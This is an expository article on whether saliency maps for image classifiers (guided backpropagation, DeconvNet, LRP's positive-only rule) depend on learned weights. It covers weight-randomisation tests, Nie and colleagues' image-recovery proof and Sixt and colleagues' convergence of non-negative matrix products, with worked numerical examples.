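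The effect appears even in a single row of pixels. Suppose their brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, and the filter computes −2 times each pixel plus 1 times its right-hand neighbour. The five sums are −1, −1, 3, −5 and −5. Only the third is positive, so only the third unit is on, and the gradient is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0). A filter with the weights 2 and −1 turns on every unit except the third, and the gradient is (2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1), where the first and last values differ only because the row ends there. Neither filter's weights were learned, yet both maps single out the two pixels where the brightness jumps. A filter with two positive weights would keep every unit on and show no edge, so the effect occurs only where an edge switches units on or off. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they did not prove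 it.

This analysis gave some support to their comparison with an edge detector. Of all the maps they tested, those from guided backpropagation and its variants had the highest SSIM with the edge detector's output and also changed least under randomisation. When they multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which blacks out everything except the edges, the result looked much like the guided maps. They concluded that one could reasonably see some saliency methods as a form of image processing that needs no training, like edge detection or noise removal. The comparison is only an analogy, because it doesn't derive the guided maps from the backward rule, but it helps to explain why people find such maps convincing. An object's edges lie on the object, so a viewer who already knows the correct class sees the expected thing highlighted.

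### The bug in the guided maps

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the cascade on VGG-16 and got different results for guided backpropagation. In a footnote, they say they confirmed that a bug in the code Adebayo and colleagues had used kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers were random.

The claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the weights at all was therefore wrong. Its maps depend on the early layers, as Nie and colleagues had also found. The X-ray example, which Sixt and colleagues do not mention, is also doubtful, because the bug could have affected its comparison of a trained network with a fully randomized one.

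Sixt and colleagues confirmed the result for the last layers. When they randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. They argued that a method that ignores this layer cannot explain a prediction faithfully, since the layer determines which class gets the highest score. They found that several other methods, including the positive-only rule, also ignore later layers, and traced this to a property of long products of non-negative matrices. A developer could thus use guided backpropagation to notice damage to the first layers of a network, but not to the layers that determine which class is chosen.

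### The small network with new output weights

Suppose the first step of a cascade replaces the output weights of the small network with three hidden units, (2, 1, −0.5), with a random draw, (1, −2, −3), and leaves the hidden layer alone. For the input (2, 1), the hidden units are still 1, 0 and 3, and the ReLU mask is still (on, off, on), but the output falls from 0.5 to 1 − 9 = −8.

The gradient now passes the signal (1, 0, −3) to the hidden units and gives 1 × (1, −1) − 3 × (1, 1) = (−2, −4). Guided backpropagation also drops the negative signal at the third unit, so it keeps only (1, 0, 0) and gives (1, −1). The positive-only rule assigns the whole output of −8 to the first unit, the only one with a positive contribution, and from there to $x_1$. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of the old and new maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they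 are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

| | Output weights (2, 1, −0.5) | Output weights (1, −2, −3) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | −8 | |
| Gradient | (1.5, −2.5) | (−2, −4) | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | (3, −2.5) | (−4, −4) | −0.09 |
| DeconvNet | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Positive-only rule | (0.5, 0) | (−8, 0) | −1 |

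A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output of the original network but lowers that of the new one. The gradient shows this change, but the guided map gives $x_1$ a positive score in both networks, and the two guided maps are identical after rescaling for display.

The positive-only map keeps its pattern but flips its sign. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw such flips when they randomised the last layer of a real network, so they compared each new map with both the original and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity. Without this step, a map that marks the same pixels could count as completely changed.

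The argument depends on these particular weights, because other draws would change the guided map too. With output weights of (−1, 2, 3), guided backpropagation blocks the first unit and passes the third, so the map becomes (3, 3), at right angles to the old one. If the first and third weights are both negative, the map is blank. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the guided map keeps its direction in only a quarter of draws. The stability of guided maps in VGG-16 must therefore come from something that a network with three hidden units lacks.

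### A pass mark in 2026

Weight randomisation is easy to add to a study because it requires only a second copy of the network, with no annotated images or retraining. By 2026, researchers working on crops, sign language, driving and weather were using it to support the reliability of their saliency maps.

Some researchers treat dependence on learned weights as a standard that explanations should meet. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise hand signs and explained it with Grad-CAM. When they randomised the network's classifier and final stage, the maps became nearly uniform. They concluded that the maps meet "a model-sensitivity criterion that many published saliency analyses fail". Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, ran the same check on a network that identifies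 crop diseases and drew the same conclusion.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector, and uses the test to answer that objection. After full randomisation, the maps of 100 ImageNet photographs had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped. An edge detector's output would not have changed at all, so these maps clearly show more than edges. But randomising every layer at once doesn't show which layers mattered. Guided backpropagation is insensitive to the last layers but responds to random early layers, so a method like it could pass this version of the test.

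There is no agreed threshold for passing a weight-randomisation test. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), the maps for a steering network still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals after all the weights were randomised. The paper takes this as evidence that the maps depend substantially on the trained weights, and attributes the remaining similarity to the geometry of the input. Whether a map passes can also depend on the similarity score used. For one kind of map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), cosine similarity stayed at 0.96 after full randomisation, while the overlap between the top-scoring 10% of the original and randomised maps fell to about the level of chance.

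Saini and Manikandan (2026) used the test more carefully in *FedXCrop*. They randomised a leaf-disease classifier from the output down and used rank correlation to compare the maps of 40 apple leaves before and after. For Grad-CAM, the correlation fell to 0.39 once the classifier layer was random. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.75 at that point and 0.81 after one more block, and it fell to 0.32 or less only when earlier blocks were random too. They called SmoothGrad's result a partial failure and took it into account when interpreting their other results. SmoothGrad's highest-scored pixel lay on diseased tissue in 61% to 64% of the pictures, about twice as often as Grad-CAM's. This is weaker evidence for SmoothGrad than it would normally be, because diseased spots differ from healthy leaf in colour and texture, so a method that mostly follows the image would find them anyway.

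A record of passes and failures loses this kind of detail. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing both the weight test and the label test, citing Adebayo and colleagues, who found that the input image stayed visible in both methods' maps. Newer results are more favourable to the two methods, at least outside photography. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that both do well on a weather-forecasting network across five random draws. It also compares the maps with the input to check directly whether they merely copy it.

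Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, tested four methods on Aurora, a large weather model, with three forecasts and five random draws. After full randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients, RISE and a third method were almost constant in all 15 runs, and the gradient map was almost constant in ten. RISE hides parts of the input and records only how the output changes, so its near-constant maps suggest that the randomised model had almost stopped responding to its input. In that case, nearly any method that uses the model would have passed the test. Koprolin and colleagues claim that passing is necessary for a trustworthy map but does not establish scientific validity.

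Other papers use the test to rank methods instead of passing or failing them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods by how similar their maps remain after full randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 and treats lower similarity as stronger dependence on the weights, while acknowledging criticism of the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and measures fidelity as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after. A program that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would score close to the maximum on this measure.

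The noise program shows why a method can pass the test without being faithful. The test can establish that a map changes when the weights do, but not that it changes in the right way. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the weight and label tests as necessary, but not sufficient, for a method to count as an explanation. Their necessity is also disputed, since some researchers question how much a faithful map should change when only the later weights are random.

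The two Grad-CAM studies illustrate the gap, because the randomisation check came out the same in both but a deletion test did not. The deletion test is a form of occlusion test that removes pixels in order of their scores and tracks the probability of the predicted class. The area under the resulting curve should be smaller for a faithful map than for a random order. In the sign-language study, it was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order. In the crop study, it was 0.34 and 0.36 for two versions of Grad-CAM and 0.225 for a random order, so removing pixels at random lowered the probability more than removing them in the maps' order. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the leaf filling most of the picture, which leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere when one region is removed. Their maps did slightly better than a random order in an insertion test, which restores pixels instead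 of removing them.

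## Whether guided backpropagation and DeconvNet recover the image instead of explaining the output

Randomizing the output weights usually changes the guided backpropagation map of the network with three hidden units, but the map looks the same in VGG-16. Nie and colleagues' explanation depends on the number of filters. They proved that with many random filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class score it starts from. They concluded that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both perform "(partial) image recovery which is unrelated to the network decisions". The proof covers only random weights, and their argument for trained networks is less rigorous.

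### A network with random filters

The proof starts with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer that computes the class scores. (Nie and colleagues call this a three-layer network because they count the input.) The convolutional layer applies $N$ filters, $w_1$ to $w_N$, to each of $J$ overlapping patches of the image, $y_1$ to $y_J$. The score of a class is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J}v_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j),$$

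where $w_i\cdot y_j$ is the weighted sum of the patch's pixels and $v_{ij}$ is the output weight that connects this response to the class. Every entry of every filter and every output weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

A backward pass from $S$ begins with the output weights, applies its rule at the ReLU, and multiplies what remains by the filters. Nie and colleagues' lemma puts the three methods into one formula:

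$$\text{map}=\frac1Z\sum_{j}P_j\Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\,w_i\Big).$$

Here $P_j$ puts a patch-sized result back at the position of patch $j$ in an otherwise blank image, and $Z$ rescales the map for display. The methods differ only in the coefficients $a_{ij}$:

$$\text{gradient: } v_{ij}\,[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\qquad \text{DeconvNet: } v_{ij}\,[v_{ij}>0]\qquad \text{guided: } v_{ij}\,[v_{ij}>0]\,[w_i\cdot y_j>0].$$

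So at each patch, all of these maps are weighted sums of the filters. Since the filters are random, one might expect the sums to be random too.

### Why the active filters add up to the patch

An example with two-pixel patches shows how summing the active filters can approximately recover a patch's direction. Drawn as an arrow, the patch (3, 4) points at 53°. Suppose there are 12 filters of equal length, spaced 30° apart around the circle. A filter activates its unit if it lies within 90° of the patch, so the six filters from −30° to 120° are on, and their sum points at 45°. With 36 filters spaced 10° apart, 18 are on and their sum points at 55°. Adding more filters brings the sum closer to the direction of the patch. The filters contain no information about the patch, so the match comes from the ReLU mask, which keeps only the half that point roughly the same way as the patch.

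Guided backpropagation also drops the filters with negative output weights, which are about half of the active ones. Because the output weights are independent of the filters, this removes filters evenly across all directions, and the sum of the rest still points towards the patch. A different class has different output weights, so a different half remains, but with enough filters the result is the same.

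Nie and colleagues make this precise with an average. When $N$ is large, the sum over filters divided by $N$ is close to its expected value. Independence then splits the expected value into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_{ij}w_i]=\mathbb{E}\big[v_{ij}[v_{ij}>0]\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[w_i[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

The first factor is the mean of a normal variable whose negative values are set to zero. To get the second, we rotate the coordinates so that one axis points along the patch. This doesn't change the normal distribution, which is the same in every direction. Whether the unit is on then depends only on the coordinate along the patch. The other coordinates are negative as often as positive, so they average to zero. The coordinate along the patch counts only when it is positive, so its average contribution equals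 the first factor. The expected sum therefore points in the direction of the patch, and putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the image.

The same calculation gives zero for the other two methods.

| | Average backward signal | Average of the filters that it multiplies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | along the patch | 0 |
| DeconvNet | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | along the patch | along the patch |

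The gradient keeps negative output weights, so it subtracts an active filter as often as it adds one. DeconvNet ignores the ReLU mask, so its filters point in all directions and cancel. In both cases only random fluctuations around zero remain, and Nie and colleagues prove in their second theorem that both maps are approximately Gaussian noise. Recovering the image in this network requires both applying the ReLU mask and removing negative signals.

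The final step for guided backpropagation loses the length of each patch, because $y_j/\lVert y_j\rVert$ preserves only its direction. The same loss occurs in one-bit compressed sensing, which tries to reconstruct a signal from only the signs of many weighted sums. *One-bit compressed sensing with partial Gaussian circulant matrices* (2017) explains that when all thresholds are zero, one can hope to recover only the signal's direction. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all patches have the same length.

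Real patches differ in length, since a patch of bright sky has larger pixel values than a patch of shadow. If we cut the earlier row of pixels (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5) into overlapping patches of two, divide each patch by its length and add the patches back in place, the four middle pixels become 1.41, 0.90, 1.69 and 1.41. (The two end pixels are left out because they belong to only one patch each.) The dark and bright stretches both score 1.41, and the scores differ from that only at the jump in brightness. When patches differ in length, then, guided backpropagation recovers something closer to the edges of the image than to the image. That may help explain why it resembles an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from trained VGG-16 with the output of a filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour, and found them very similar, except that the guided maps left out some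 of the background.

### Why local connections matter

The number of filters needed for a good average depends on how many numbers each filter contains. If a filter has $p$ entries and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error in the average, Nie and colleagues' bound is of order

$$N\sim\frac{p}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out slowly growing factors. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 entries, so an error of 0.1 takes about 2,700 filters by this formula. They describe the requirement as at most of the order of a thousand. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every pixel value, so $p$ is about 150,000 for a standard photograph and the same error would take about 15 million units. Guided backpropagation should therefore recover images in convolutional networks but not in fully connected ones of realistic size.

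They tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat and two random networks. One was convolutional, with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels applied at every second position, and the other had a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. In the convolutional network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. All three methods produced noise in the fully connected network.

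Nie and colleagues then varied the number of filters from 8 to 64 and the number of fully connected units from 5,000 to 70,000. They shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels to make the largest fully connected networks computationally feasible. The guided map became clearer as either network grew, but 70,000 fully connected units still gave a worse picture than 64 filters.

The result for 64 filters also shows that the bound is conservative. It gives a number of filters that guarantees recovery, but fewer may be enough. Each of these filters has 147 entries, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take almost 15,000 filters. Overlap between patches probably accounts for part of the gap, because with these filters a pixel away from the border belongs to about a dozen patches, and the errors in their separate averages partly cancel. A cat is also recognisable in a reconstruction that is far from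 accurate.

### How max-pooling lets DeconvNet recover the image

DeconvNet gave noise in the random network because it did not use the mask, but max-pooling can serve as a rough substitute. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the largest value in a pooling window almost always belongs to an active unit. When DeconvNet sends its signal to that position, it selects active units without using the mask, and its coefficients become approximately those of guided backpropagation.

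When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random convolutional network, DeconvNet's noise turned into a recognisable cat, while the other two maps looked much the same as before. This explains DeconvNet's failure in Springenberg and colleagues' network without pooling, and Samek and colleagues' finding that its map for a class was the same for every digit. It also fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's measurements of how much of a photograph the switches preserve. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) likewise reports that the switches capture considerable information, which nobody had yet studied thoroughly with a mathematical model.

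The substitute is imperfect. When every unit in a window was off, the switch still selects one, so DeconvNet adds a filter that did not match its patch. In both DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, a unit that was on but smaller than its neighbour receives no signal. Using more filters improves the average in guided backpropagation but does not remove these mismatches from DeconvNet. Nie and colleagues suggest that the mismatches cause the texture-like pattern in DeconvNet's maps.

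### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, the first layer's filters receive signals from the layers above instead of single output weights. Nie and colleagues argue that if all the weights are random, these signals are approximately independent normal draws with mean 0, so the rest of the proof still applies. In this argument, they treat a unit's on or off state as independent of any single weight that feeds it, because that state depends on a sum of many terms.

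Each neglected dependence is small, but a wide layer has many of them, so the approximation is rougher than the proof for a single layer. However, the error seems to strengthen the theorem's conclusion. Applying the half-space argument to the second layer suggests that the signals in guided backpropagation are not centred on zero and that they favour first-layer units that responded strongly. This would improve the recovery, because strong responses come from the filters that best match the patch.

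Nie and colleagues' experiments agree with the conclusion. In VGG-16 with random weights, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both reproduced the cat in detail, while the gradient was noise. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip layers, gave similar results, apart from a grid-like texture. They guessed that the skip connections caused the texture and left the analysis to later work.

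### What changes after training

Adebayo and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are invariant, under certain conditions, to random Gaussian initialisation. This invariance is between random networks, but their own tests start from a trained network, whose filters are not independent draws from a normal distribution. Nie and colleagues therefore needed a separate argument for trained networks, with one part for the convolutional layers and one for the dense layers.

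Trained filters occupy only a small part of the space of possible patches. Suppose a layer for two-pixel patches has learned filters at 0°, 30° and 60°. A patch that points anywhere between 150° and 270° is more than 90° from all of them, so it activates nothing and guided backpropagation leaves it blank. Nie and colleagues call this range the dead zone. A patch outside the dead zone still appears in the map, but as a sum of the filters it activated, which no longer surround it evenly. The map of a trained network therefore shows the parts of the image that activate a path through the network. This explains why more of the background disappeared from the guided map as Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into more of VGG-16's convolutional layers.

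In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) provide newer evidence on how much trained layers filter out. For each convolutional layer of a network, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the layer's input patches from its output. They then gave the layer random weights and fitted a new decoder to the same patches. In VGG-16, the decoder explained 2.9 percentage points less of the variation in the patches with trained weights than with random ones, averaged over 13 layers. The largest average difference among their nine ImageNet networks was 10.3 points, in AlexNet.

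The dead zone is consistent with another of their results. When they adjusted VGG-16's random layers so that each channel was active as often as in the trained network, the decoder's score fell by 6.8 points. Copying the directions of the trained weights raised the score by 2.9 points. The rarer activity of trained units thus removes information, while the directions of their weights preserve some.

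But because the net difference is small, the layers may still carry a good deal of information about the background even when a guided map leaves it blank. A decoder trained on their output can recover what a fixed backward rule leaves out. However, Spiridonov and colleagues measured one layer at a time, so small losses could still add up over the whole network.

For the dense layers, Nie and colleagues write the map for class $k$ as a sum over the units of the first dense layer:

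$$\text{map}_k=\frac1Z\sum_m r_{mk}\,F_m(x),$$

where $F_m(x)$ is the map that unit $m$ alone would produce and $r_{mk}$ is the signal that reaches it from class $k$. The backward ReLU makes every $r_{mk}$ zero or positive. If all the units produce about the same map, the sum is that map multiplied by a positive number. The class affects only this number, and rescaling for display removes it.

The gradient differs because its signals can be negative. Positive and negative signals can cancel what the units' maps have in common, leaving the differences between them, which depend on the class.

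The step from the formula to class insensitivity depends on the units having similar maps, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Nie and colleagues show histograms of the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units in trained VGG-16, whose first dense layer has 4,096 units. A histogram shows how many weights have each size but not which inputs they belong to, so two units with identical histograms could respond to different parts of the image and produce different maps.

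The better evidence is the experiment in which random dense layers left the guided map almost unchanged. Sixt and colleagues describe their randomisation results as consistent with this analysis. They add that guided backpropagation fails differently from the positive-only rule, because the backward ReLU makes its backward pass nonlinear.

"Unrelated to the network decisions" is still too strong for a trained network, because the network's class scores depend on the same convolutional responses that shape the guided map. The map could show a developer that a patch activates nothing in the network, but not whether an active patch raised or lowered the class score.

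### Two classes and an altered panda

Nie and colleagues compared each method's maps for two random classes. The gradient maps were the farthest apart, and the guided backpropagation maps were slightly closer together than DeconvNet's. When they repeated the comparison in VGG-16 with random weights, the gradient maps again differed far more than the others. That network's class scores are meaningless, so its gradient maps for two classes differ only as two patterns of noise do. Although a small distance between maps is good evidence that a method ignores the class, a large distance doesn't show that the method has found the pixels that matter for each class.

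They also tested what happens when the prediction changes but the picture hardly does. They altered a photograph of a panda using the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. VGG-16 then classified the photograph as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same, so neither would have helped someone find the cause of the mistake.

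This single photograph is more convincing as evidence against guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient. Gradient maps are noisy, so the gradient map might also have changed after an equally large alteration that didn't change the prediction. An altered panda image that VGG-16 still recognised as a panda would have been a useful control.

The random network gives another reason not to treat a change in the gradient map as a sign that the map is informative. Its gradient is exactly correct and, unlike guided backpropagation, changes completely with each new draw of the weights. The map still looks like static, because the network's response to its pixels has no pattern to find. Guided backpropagation on the same network shows a clear picture of a cat that the network has never learned to recognise.

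## Whether positive-only relevance rules lose the weights of later layers

The positive-only rule's maps stay much the same when the last layers of a network are random. Nie and colleagues' proof about guided backpropagation does not cover this rule, which has no ReLU in its backward pass. Sixt and colleagues explain the result by showing that the rule multiplies the output score by one matrix per layer, and that none of these matrices has a negative entry. A long product of such matrices gives nearly the same pattern for any starting point, so the later layers can change little except the map's scale or sign.

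### One matrix per layer

For a given picture, the positive-only rule passes relevance down in fixed shares. The shares for layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l$, with a column for each upper unit and a row for each lower unit, and the map is a product of these matrices and the output relevance:

$$ R_{\text{input}}=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,R_{\text{output}}.$$

Every column adds up to 1. $R_{\text{output}}$ contains the score of the explained class and zeros for all other classes, so the choice of class affects the map only through this rightmost factor in the product.

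Suppose that each layer has two units and the same matrix of shares,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first upper unit passes 80% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 20% to the second. The second upper unit passes 30% to the first lower unit and 70% to the second. The table shows how a relevance of 1 from each upper unit is distributed as it passes down through several layers.

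| Layers | Start at the first unit | Start at the second unit | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.5625, 0.4375) | 0.99 |

Each layer halves the gap between the two results, and both approach (0.6, 0.4). If the two upper units were the scores for "cat" and "dog", their maps would differ clearly after one layer but hardly after four. A negative score would reverse the sign of the map without changing its pattern, as in the small network with new output weights.

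A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns point along the same line. It can then be written as $C=c\,\gamma^{T}$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^{T}v)$. The result is always a multiple of $c$, because $v$ affects only the number $\gamma^{T}v$.

Sixt and colleagues illustrate the convergence with a shrinking cone. The columns of $Z_1$ are vectors with no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Multiplying by $Z_2$ produces new columns that combine the old ones with no negative coefficients, so they stay inside the cone. In the example, the two columns point at 14° and 67° after one layer, 23° and 51° after two, and 31° and 38° after four. The layers nearest the input set the cone, and each later layer can only produce directions inside the remaining cone, so the later layers lose their influence while the early ones keep theirs.

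The same thing happens in Markov chains, processes that move between states with fixed probabilities. Many settle into the same long-run distribution wherever they start. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the relevance of a path through a network factorises like the probability of a path through such a chain. The comparison is exact for the positive-only rule because its shares, like probabilities, are never negative and add up to 1.

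### What the theorem excludes

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that are bounded in size and approach a limit. Their product converges to a rank-1 matrix unless the limit has a column of zeros, which has no direction, or two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row is non-zero in both, which means that the two units receive their positive contributions from entirely different inputs. The identity matrix is the simplest example, because multiplying it by itself any number of times leaves it unchanged.

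VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so a theorem about infinite products doesn't establish how close the product of its layers' matrices comes to rank 1. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated products of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. Products of non-negative matrices approached a single direction exponentially fast, even when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the remaining differences in direction were below the computer's numerical precision.

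The simulation treated every convolution as if its filters covered a single position. Real convolutions converge more slowly across the whole picture, because units that are far apart receive input from different patches and their columns are orthogonal. For example, in two unconnected copies of the two-unit example, relevance settles into the proportions 0.6 to 0.4 within each copy, but relevance that starts in one copy stays there. Filters of 1 by 1 pixel likewise mix the channels at each position without mixing positions. Larger filters overlap, so relevance gradually spreads between positions. In the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, the grid is only 7 by 7, so a few layers of 3 by 3 filters are enough to connect most positions.

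### Measurements on three networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. They trained the small network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. All results come from 200 validation images.

The researchers compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. For the methods that converge, including the positive-only rule and guided backpropagation, the SSIM was very close to 1. For the rest it was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, they used the positive-only rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After scaling both maps to between 0 and 1, they reported an L1 difference of 0.000371. The methods split into the same two groups when the researchers randomised the weights from the output down. The converging methods kept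 an SSIM close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were random.

Neither comparison shows where in the network the information disappears. To find out, Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence:

1. Choose a layer and replace the relevance there with two vectors of random numbers.
2. Pass both vectors down through the trained network with the method's own rule.
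3. At each lower layer, compute the cosine between the two results.

A cosine of 1 means the relevance arriving from later layers no longer affects the direction of the relevance passed back. The network keeps its trained weights throughout, so the objection to testing random networks does not apply. Using five random vectors for each image gave 1,000 paths to measure.

Every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached a cosine of at least 0.99 in some setting. The positive-only rule was among the fastest to do so, and its median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the small CIFAR-10 network.

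In convolutional layers, the researchers computed the cosine separately at each position. A value near 1 therefore means that the way relevance is divided among the channels at a position no longer depends on the layers above, though the total amount there may. This distinction matters for the remedies that LRP's supporters proposed.

### Why negative relevance matters

The basic LRP rule uses signed contributions, so its matrices contain negative entries and the theorem does not apply. If the 0.3 in the example becomes −0.3, the angle between the columns grows instead of shrinking, and its cosine is −0.16 after one layer, −0.32 after two and −0.46 after four.

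Negative entries remove the guarantee of convergence, but convergence can still occur. Another LRP rule, the αβ-rule, computes positive and negative shares separately, multiplies them by α and β respectively, and subtracts the negative part, with α − β = 1. The positive-only rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. Sixt and colleagues found that the common setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged. With α = 5, β = 4, the maps were noisier, and they converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50.

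DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, compares the network's activations for a picture with those for a reference, such as a blurred copy, and passes the differences back. It keeps positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ apart but lets each affect the other. Leaving out a mask, its rule for positive relevance at a weighted sum is

$$r^+_{\text{below}}=W_+^{T}\,r^+ + W_-^{T}\,r^-,$$

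where $W_+$ holds the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. The second term turns negative relevance into positive relevance when it passes through a negative weight. This makes sense, because an input that suppresses a unit that counts against a class is evidence for that class.

Sixt and colleagues then removed the mixing, so that positive weights carried only positive relevance and negative weights only negative relevance. This left two separate chains of matrices. The positive chain meets the theorem's condition directly, and the negative chain meets it once its matrices are multiplied in pairs, since the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative ones. As predicted, the altered method converged, and it was among the fastest to do so, although numerical instability made the measurement unreliable in the first layers of ResNet-50. This experiment is good evidence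 for their explanation, because it changed only the handling of signs.

### Removing weights instead of randomising them

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* objects that the matrix argument does not cover guided backpropagation, a limitation Sixt and colleagues had acknowledged. It also objects that their account implies that no change to the top layers should affect the map. The paper tests this by setting most of the weights in VGG-16's upper layers to zero, keeping 0.25% of the input units in a dense layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights in the same layers had little effect.

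The result shows that the maps depend on the upper layers in some way. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes a limit and excludes matrices with empty or unconnected columns. VGG-16's convolutional layers also converge mainly at each position, so cutting most of the connections above them can change which positions receive any relevance.

### Composite rules

LRP's own developers had noticed that the positive-only rule hardly distinguished classes, but researchers had chosen it for other reasons. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes it as a parameter-free default for images, one that gives positive explanations. Montavon and colleagues report that it was more stable than α = 2, β = 1 on the deep network GoogLeNet.

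Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, wrote that using the αβ-rule in every layer tends to mark the same features regardless of class. Using the basic rule in every layer of a deep network gives very noisy maps. They recommended a composite that uses the basic rule, or a stabilised version of it, in the dense layers near the output and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Some versions add a flat rule near the input, which spreads relevance evenly and ignores the weights there.

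The test used about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, many of which show several kinds of object, and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one labelled class each. The table gives the average share of positive relevance that fell inside the box around the labelled object.

| Method | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, with the positive-only rule in convolutional layers | 0.54 | 0.69 |
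| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Basic rule in every layer | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.32 | 0.55 |

By this measure, the composite had a large advantage over the positive-only rule on Pascal VOC but none on ImageNet, although it did somewhat better on ImageNet when the researchers gave small objects more weight. One would expect this if the positive-only rule finds objects regardless of class, since ignoring class does little harm when there is only one object. The test measures location, so it supports a claim about faithfulness only if the networks relied on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the class score more.

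Sixt and colleagues replied that the composite solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, its maps did change when they randomised the weights, but the change looked like whole regions brightening or dimming while the fine structure stayed the same. This was because the relevance vectors, by their cosine measure, did not converge in the dense layers but began to converge as soon as the αβ-rule took over. In the example of the two side-by-side copies, the dense layers can change how much relevance goes to the left and right copies, but not the pattern within each. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole picture either.

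Newer composites often use the gamma rule, which keeps some negative contributions. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), γ = 0 typically gives noisy maps, and larger values, especially in the lower layers, give more robust ones. The theorem does not cover the gamma rule at finite values of γ, but the αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 shows that a rule with negative shares can still converge. Each composite would therefore need to be tested for convergence.

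Some evidence for these alternatives comes from tests where the right answer is known. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) reports tests on artificial networks of connected nodes, in which the researchers chose the nodes that carried the signal. When those nodes formed a structured pattern, the gamma rule and the stabilised basic rule always ranked a true node first and gave the true nodes about 93% to 98% of the relevance. The positive-only and αβ rules did worse, although the models were equally accurate. All the rules did poorly when the signal was very sparse. The experiment doesn't show whether convergence caused the difference, because dropping negative contributions could hurt a map even in a single layer.

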